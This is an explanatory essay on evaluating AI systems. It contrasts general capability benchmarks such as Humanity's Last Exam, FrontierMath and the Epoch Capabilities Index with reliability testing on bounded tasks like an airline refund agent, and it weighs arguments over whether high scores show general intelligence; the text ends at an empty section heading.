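# Reliability on bounded tasks and general capability benchmarks as ways of evaluating AI

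## Exams, benchmarks and reliability: the basic ideas

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems have two main ways of finding out what a system can do. They can give it a broad set of test questions and compare its score with other systems' scores, or they can have it do one job many times and count how often it gets the job right. The two methods can leave very different impressions of the same system, because a system that passes an exam written for experts can still get an easy job wrong one time in twenty.

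*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 544 simple questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted only if they got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

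These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which skews it towards questions that models find hard. Still, models that do well on graduate-level exams sometimes fail these questions, which most people can answer.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. One of the best known is Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. The two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions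 in over a hundred subjects. One contributor asked how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asked for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

The organisers tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Some 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Expert reviewers then cut these to a public set of 2,500, and the organisers kept another set private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public one.

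Scoring is mostly automatic. The model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer, which is either a choice from a list or a short exact response. A second model compares that answer with the official one, allowing for harmless differences such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The organisers also ask each model to state its confidence, because a system is more useful if it reports low confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, and the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 89 percentage points.

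Benchmarks that test whether a model can complete a task, rather than answer a question, need different grading rules. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, describes two such benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model completes a scientific computing task and passes only if its work passes every check. In FrontierCode 2.0, the model changes real software, and the grade depends on whether the software's maintainers would accept the change.

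Artificial Analysis combines nine such benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index, in which office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each get a quarter of the weight. When people talk about a model's general capability, meaning its performance across many kinds of task, they usually have scores like this in mind. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

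A combined score can hide large differences between the abilities it measures. One component of the index is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, the average of 78% on questions that call for reasoning and 58% on questions that call for knowledge.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions, is an example. In the score table that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a difference of about seven questions, which would tell a buyer almost nothing about which model to choose. The same models range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, so a buyer would learn much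 more from those scores.

The practical maximum score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* likewise predicts that leading models will reach the exam's "noise ceiling", the point past which a higher score mostly reflects flaws in the questions. The exam's makers have prepared a cleaned and partly replaced version for when that happens.

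Testers can also keep a benchmark useful for longer by removing questions that have become easy. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five of their attempts and now scores models on the remaining 40.

### The record, 2020 to 2026

The researchers behind MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, released it in September 2020. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a site that tracks benchmarks, puts the first scores above 90% at 2024 or earlier, without stating whether the models had tools. (Tools here means such things as web search or the ability to run code.)

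GPQA followed in November 2023. Its questions were meant to be hard to answer by searching the web, and for people they largely are. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, experts with doctorates score 65% on the Diamond set, while skilled non-experts score only 34% even with web access. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% in September 2026, though OpenAI's table does not show whether tools were allowed for that test.

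Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, and its scores are harder to compare because testers used different rules. The table below draws on Artificial Analysis, OpenAI, the exam's makers and two news articles from early 2026: the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The latest entry is a result from the Chinese developer Moonshot, listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

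| Date | Model | Score on HLE | Tools allowed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | Not stated | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Not stated | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% | Not stated | University of Sydney |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Not stated | Live Science |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% (text-only questions) | Not stated | Artificial Analysis |
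| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | Yes | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | Yes | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | Yes | LLM Reference |

Test conditions account for some of the differences between rows. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% when Artificial Analysis tested it on the 2,158 questions that have no images. In OpenAI's table, the same model scored 63.8% with tools, about eight points higher.

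GPT-4o's score of 2.7% was low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that models of that time could answer. If they had kept those questions, scores would have started higher and risen less steeply. The rise is still large, and it is not over. Humanity's Last Exam is not yet saturated by the definition above, since Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields and the top models still differ from one another by several points.

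Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose much faster. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, the hardest in the FrontierMath collection, which can take a specialist several days. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Later that year Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version of the test. Epoch AI ran that test with its standard setup, which lets a model run Python code. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, again without stating whether tools were allowed. Two of the 43 problems are public and do not normally count, so 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41.

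OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has privileged access to part of it, which could cast doubt on that last result. Before the revision, it had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But a model that misses only one problem in 41 can't be failing many of the problems its developer never saw.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. MMLU lasted more than three years by Codesota's dates, and Humanity's Last Exam is nearly two years old and still leaves models some room to improve. Scores on Tier 4 went from under 10% to nearly full marks within a year. Two years is a fair rule of thumb, but benchmarks vary widely.

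### A bounded task: the refund agent

A bounded task is a job whose inputs, permitted actions, conditions of use and standard of success are written down in advance. Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent's inputs are the customer's typed messages and the booking record. Its only permitted actions are to cancel a booking, refund the card used to pay for it, issue travel credit, or pass the case to a member of staff.

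The airline gives the agent written rules. A customer gets a full refund on request within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. After 24 hours, a customer with a non-refundable ticket can cancel for travel credit but not for cash. The agent must refer any refund above $1,000, and any case the rules do not cover, to staff. It works only in English, only on bookings made directly with the airline, and only while the booking database is running.

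The agent succeeds if it refunds the right amount to the right card exactly once (or refunds nothing when nothing is due), changes no other record, and tells the customer truthfully what happened. If a customer who bought a non-refundable ticket three days ago asks for the money back because a parent is sick, the correct outcome is an offer of credit, and a reply that promises cash is a failure even if it is kind and fluent.

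The airline can check most of this by inspecting the database after each conversation. Some benchmarks work the same way. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, according to Artificial Analysis, models carry out office procedures and the grade depends on the final state of the databases.

A bounded task can be hard, and a benchmark may consist entirely of bounded tasks. Reliability tests and benchmarks differ in the conclusions people draw from them. People usually treat a benchmark score as evidence of something wider than the questions, such as skill in mathematics, whereas an airline testing its refund agent wants to know how well it handles refunds. If the agent handles 99% of requests correctly, the airline has learned a good deal about that job under those conditions, but very little about how the agent would handle a booking made through a travel agency.

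### Once, on average, every time

"The system can do it" may mean that the system has succeeded once, that it succeeds in most attempts, or that it succeeds in every attempt. Tests of GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, show how much these can differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of the model on the 48 private problems then in the set, one through OpenAI's web app and the other on Epoch AI's own setup. The model solved six problems in each run, but it solved eight at least once and only four both times. Its success rate was therefore 17% if one success was enough, 13% if the runs were averaged, and 8% if both runs had to succeed. Researchers write these three quantities as pass@k, pass@1 and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

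Which of them matters depends on how much harm a failure does and who will notice it. A mathematician looking for a proof can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that checks out. The airline can't do this, because each attempt moves somebody's money. If its agent is right 95% of the time and handles 10,000 requests a month, about 500 customers a month get the wrong outcome.

Even the average doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable, which the airline would want to know. Imagine two agents that are both right 95% of the time. One fails at random, so any request has a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong. The other always fails when two passengers share a booking, which happens in one request in twenty, and only then. The airline can send shared bookings to its staff and use the second agent for everything else, but it can't do the same with the first because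 it doesn't know which requests will fail. It could tell the two agents apart by repeating the same requests several times, but not from a single run through a list of test cases.

### Three views of what to measure

Some people read AI systems' exam scores as evidence of general intelligence. On this view, a system that does well in mathematics, science, coding and office work has the breadth that the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) was meant to capture, which is roughly the range and level of human cognitive ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, though neither named a test for it. *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions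 with definite answers but would not be enough to suggest AGI.

Others think it is better to measure reliability on defined tasks. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, point out that a bar exam predicts whether a person will be a competent lawyer because the understanding people need to pass carries over to the job. They see no reason to assume the same of a language model, and advise users to write their own tests based on the work they need done. The airline would therefore test how well the AI handles refunds and decide beforehand how many errors it can accept.

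A third group agrees that exam scores are weak evidence of general intelligence but does not want to replace them with a list of jobs. This group thinks AI systems are unusual because they can take on work that nobody specified in advance, so generality needs its own measure. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of generality, places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test records both whether the system finishes and how many actions it needs, because the number of actions indicates how much experience it took to learn the environment. The refund test does not measure this kind of learning, since the airline wrote down the rules before the agent began.

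## The case that broad test scores show general intelligence

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might one day see roughly that time, and perhaps that model, as the point when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, then wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

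Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works autonomously and does better than people at most work that has economic value, but neither Brockman nor Huang cited that definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, looked for the evidence that the two statements had left out. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, so it compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. One of the oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In a recent one, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

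The comparison was inconclusive. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and nobody had tested it directly on several of the other proposed dimensions. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

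### The argument from behaviour

A fuller argument had appeared in *Nature* seven months earlier. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four, who work in philosophy, linguistics, and computer and data science, start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that they look for ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within each (depth).

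Much of their argument is about what general intelligence doesn't require. They argue that it can't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal mastery, since no individual can do every cognitive task. Nor does a mind have to work like a human mind or surpass it. They then propose to look for general intelligence in machines as we look for it in one another. When we judge whether a colleague understands something, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than by checking inside their head, as they write in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes.

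They sort the behavioural evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they can point to a March 2025 experiment where people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. In their judgement, the leading models had already reached the first two.

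The third now seems less remote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among recent AI results a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Few people could have produced that proof, though one proof isn't a scientific revolution.

Chen and colleagues treat reliability as separate from intelligence. They argue that companies want perfect reliability because it is profitable, but that we don't require it of a person before calling them intelligent. They also argue that a model can be intelligent even if it confidently states falsehoods, since people have false memories too. This seems right, but it means that the airline in the previous section could not decide whether to let an AI agent handle its refunds just by knowing that the agent was AGI in their sense.

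In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table could hold a good answer to anything a person might type, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. When we judge other people by what they do, we also know that they have human brains, whereas with a computer we know that a large team of engineers built it. Similarly, a shopper can tell real fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocery, but shouldn't trust that glance in a town full of people who make convincing fakes.

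Maudlin is right that we judge behaviour against background knowledge, and the *Nature* argument gives this too little attention. How much this weakens the argument depends on what one means by intelligence. If it means the kind of process that goes on in people, test scores alone can't establish it. If it means being able to do most of what people do with their minds, the meaning Chen and colleagues started with, then Maudlin's table would count as intelligent, odd as that sounds. But real models are not look-up tables of that size, and it makes sense to ask whether their successes on different tests are related.

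### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single ability, which he called *g* for general intelligence, contributes to performance on all of them.

The statistical argument starts with a group of test-takers who all sit the same set of tests. For each pair of tests, the researcher computes a correlation, which is 1 if scores on the two move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In people the correlations are nearly always positive. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among test-takers. In the simple case of *K* tests in which every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the share that this sum captures is

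share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

A single weighted sum of the scores accounts for a fifth of their variance if five tests are unrelated and 100% if they are perfectly correlated. In human test batteries, the share is typically 40% to 60%. Many psychologists interpret this weighted sum, or factor, as a measure of general intelligence.

Researchers apply the same analysis to AI by substituting models for people and benchmarks for tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that result and adds a study of how the pattern has changed over time. It covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available.

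Nineteen of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs). All the correlations were positive, and one factor captured 90% of the variation. By the formula above, five tests would give the same percentage if every pair had a correlation of 0.875.

Some of this correlation arises because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together, much as shoe size and vocabulary do in children. Krakauer therefore predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed only what was left over. The factor's share fell, but only to 77%. The passage of time can't explain why a model that was unusually good at mathematics for its date was usually good at programming for its date too.

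The "fall" in the paper's title comes from splitting the models by period and repeating the analysis on four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the decline to the use of tools and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In this account, developers once improved their models in much the same way, by making them bigger, but have since begun to specialise. The evidence for a decline is thin. The last group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would account for at least a third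 of the variation even if the scores were random. When Krakauer instead added the models to a single pool one at a time, the largest factor's share never dropped below 90% and ended at 93%.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation in the scores that remained after removing the general factor. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. The negative average is very weak evidence of specialisation, because removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to sum to about zero. A model that is above average on some tests must then be below average on others. With five tests, this pushes the average correlation towards −0.25 whatever the models are like. The two positive pairs are better evidence of specialisation, although they come from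 the same 19 models.

The general factor in model scores is real and larger than the one in people, but its cause is less clear. It may arise partly because models learn from much the same internet text and their developers try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Even in people, some psychologists think test scores correlate because each test draws on an overlapping mix of many small abilities, rather than on a single general one. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the model scores are better described as general achievement than as general intelligence, because they look more like what people gain from learning than like the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

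Another limitation is that the method measures only how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. A single factor could explain 90% of the variance in scores even if every model were weak. The analysis also would not detect an ability that every model lacked completely, because the models wouldn't differ in it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor captures most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. This is harder for models released years apart, because old benchmarks saturate and early models were never tested on the new ones. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Suppose one model was tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and another model on the intermediate benchmark and a new one. Their scores on the intermediate benchmark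 show how the two models compare, and their other scores then show how much harder the new benchmark is than the old one.

The index does this for all models and benchmarks at once. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores on the assumption that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

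Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, a model at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The second ten points of capability add much less to the score than the first ten because the benchmark is nearly saturated. A harder benchmark would still clearly separate the two stronger models.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability behind many tasks, but its scores are not IQs. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

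Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The table compares that score with those of some earlier leaders, rounded to whole points.

| Model | Released | ECI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Epoch AI |
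| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | Bogaart and colleagues |

Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had been gaining about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the gain was 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Small gaps between models mean less. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, and scores move a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index. Since changing its method in November, Epoch AI can also estimate the probability that one model is better than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

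The index can't prove that a general ability exists, because it assumes one. Epoch AI also computes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which offer an indirect check. If ability were mostly narrow, these scores might be far apart, but they are fairly close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra an early overall score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That six-point gap is small compared with the 40 points between Astra's overall score and GPT-4's, although Epoch AI scales the separate scores to match the general one, which may make them look closer than they are.

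The other check is whether a different selection of benchmarks gives the same order. In people, separately constructed test batteries yield almost identical general factors. The Artificial Analysis index also ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, but it placed Claude Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, an order Epoch AI considered less likely than the reverse. The choice of tests evidently affects the ranking when two models are close.

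Neither index includes a human score, so neither can show that a model has reached human level. A high rank also doesn't guarantee good office work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models on the ECI both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

People on both sides of the argument often use *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) to compare AI with humans. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

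From the theory they take ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%, so that breadth counts for more than brilliance in one area. They split each ability into narrower ones and test these with tasks of the kind psychologists set for people, many of them easy. General knowledge, for instance, includes knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. A total of 100% would mean AGI. They scored two models, with these results:

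| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

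Other accounts give GPT-5's total as 58%. Either way, the total more than doubled between the two models in about two and a half years, which supports the view that AI is progressing steadily towards generality. The same table is evidence against the claim that AGI had arrived by 2025. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, which here means learning from experience and keeping what was learned. Both models lacked that ability completely, so an analysis of the differences between them would have missed it. Both models are now old, and we can't infer from their totals how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score.

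Weighting the abilities equally also creates a problem. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, learning new things, would score 90%, and the total alone would not reveal the gap. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory.

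Fourati's remedy is to replace the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise unevenness more and more heavily. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each average has the form

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score can lower sharply. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-based score. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

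The objection is a good one, but the new scores depend heavily on how one treats an ability that is almost absent. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Counting its missing memory as 1% instead would have raised that to about 39%, and psychological tests are not precise enough to distinguish 1% from a tiny fraction of 1%. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning tests, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

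A missing ability also may not rule out general intelligence. David Duffy, a commenter in the Daily Nous discussion, likened language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that leaves them unable to form new memories. He did not think that such a deficit means someone lacks general intelligence. Most people would probably agree about the patients, though they might not hire one for a job that requires ongoing learning.

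### Passing tests that were new

A simpler argument, which requires no index or definition, is that benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, yet new models tend to saturate the benchmarks within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's models went from under 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 to 88% on its corrected version during 2026, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

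Sceptics can object that developers train their models for the tests, which Epoch AI lists among the weaknesses of its index. A year is long enough to prepare a model for a particular kind of question. Models have also not yet mastered some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam.

But training for a particular test explains only success on that test, and models have succeeded on very varied tasks. Some are tasks that few developers have an obvious reason to prepare for. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it took six months for the best models to go from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Artificial Analysis has begun to test how well language models can plan and act in the physical world by controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on the first trial version, and the firm was already adding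 harder tasks.

It is simpler to suppose that much of what a model learns on one kind of task carries over to others than to suppose that it has only a collection of narrow skills. The narrow-skills view needs a separate explanation for the mathematics, the hacking, the card game and the robot, and will need another when a model passes the next test. A model's general ability may have large gaps, and it may work nothing like a human mind. But if nothing general carried over, it would be very hard to explain why systems keep passing such different tests so soon after people devise them.

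## The case that high exam scores do not show general intelligence

Exams sample a little behaviour, and people use the results to draw conclusions about much more. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets them drive for decades, which is reasonable because people who steer, brake and park well for an hour mostly go on doing so. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, following the testing expert Daniel Koretz, explains that a score matters only for the inferences people can draw from it. A candidate who saw the exam paper the night before may get the same mark as an honest one, but people can't draw the same conclusions from it.

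Critics of AI exam scores build on this point. Their argument has four premises:

1. An exam tests only a small sample of the abilities that people want to know about.
2. A high score is evidence of the other abilities only if, in test-takers of that kind, those abilities go together with success on the exam.
3. In people they do go together, at least to some extent.
4. Language models learn and answer questions so differently from people that the evidence about people does not cover them.

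A high exam score therefore doesn't show that a model is generally intelligent until someone has shown that exam scores and general intelligence are linked in models. The model could still be generally intelligent.

Psychologists would treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test's construct validity can be good for one group and poor for another. Arithmetic word problems measure arithmetic in adults who read English well, but may mostly measure reading in adults who are still learning English.

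### What a bar exam pass predicts

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass to practise. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, later argued in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that this comparison was too flattering, because many of the test-takers had already failed the exam once. Compared with a more typical group, GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile, according to Tech Brew (2024). Its score was still high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

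The evidence that people who pass the bar exam are fit to practise law is weaker than one might expect, though we usually draw that conclusion. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) compared the exam results of new lawyers in Nevada with ratings of their work by supervisors, peers and judges. Of the 1,414 lawyers eligible for the study, 37% took part, according to the state bar's magazine, Nevada Lawyer (2023). Lawyers with higher scores got slightly better ratings, but the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

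The Nevada study included only people who had eventually passed, so it can't show how those who never passed would have done as lawyers. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller found a clearer link in California, where lawyers with lower scores were more likely to be disciplined or lose their licence. Even there, scores only modestly predicted which lawyers would be disciplined.

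An employer who hires a newly qualified lawyer has evidence besides the exam. The candidate has usually finished law school and can remember on Friday what a client said on Monday. Examiners don't test this kind of memory because nearly everyone has it, but they can't assume that a language model does. GPT-5, for instance, scored zero for storing new memories in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues.

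The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), that a model has read so much that it has almost certainly seen questions close to those on the exam, so it may be able to answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. Such reasoning would fail when a client asks about a new technology or a court ruling from last week. They wrote that the bar exam also gives too much weight to knowledge of the law and too little to practical skills, which favours models because knowledge is their greatest strength.

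These are good reasons not to assume that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not tested it on legal work. Exams could also be more informative about models than about people. In people, language is partly separate from other abilities, and some patients who lose their speech after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that language models do not separate language from reasoning as cleanly. If so, a model's abilities may be more closely linked than a person's, though only evidence from models can settle this.

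### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, that may include the questions and answers of tests they later take. Researchers call this contamination. In the clearest early case, the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The model solved all ten of the problems from before 2021 but none of the ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for the model, the chance that its ten successes would all be on the older problems would have been 1 in 184,756.

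Narayanan and Kapoor then gave GPT-4 problems from different weeks of 2021. Its training data ended in September of that year. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

OpenAI had checked its exams for contamination, but its method could easily miss reworded questions. It stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three strings of 50 characters at random, and searched the training data for exact matches. If it found one, it removed the question and recalculated the score. A question about Maria's 12 apples would pass this check even if the model had trained on the same question about Tom's 15 pears.

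The bar exam questions were probably not in GPT-4's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI had help from legal specialists and seems to have used a fresh exam. Their doubts about what GPT-4's pass meant would apply even if the model had never seen the questions.

To limit contamination, Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions every month, generating questions at the moment of the test, and keeping some question sets under strict access controls. These measures make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering answers, but they do not make a narrow test broader.

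### Training aimed at the benchmark

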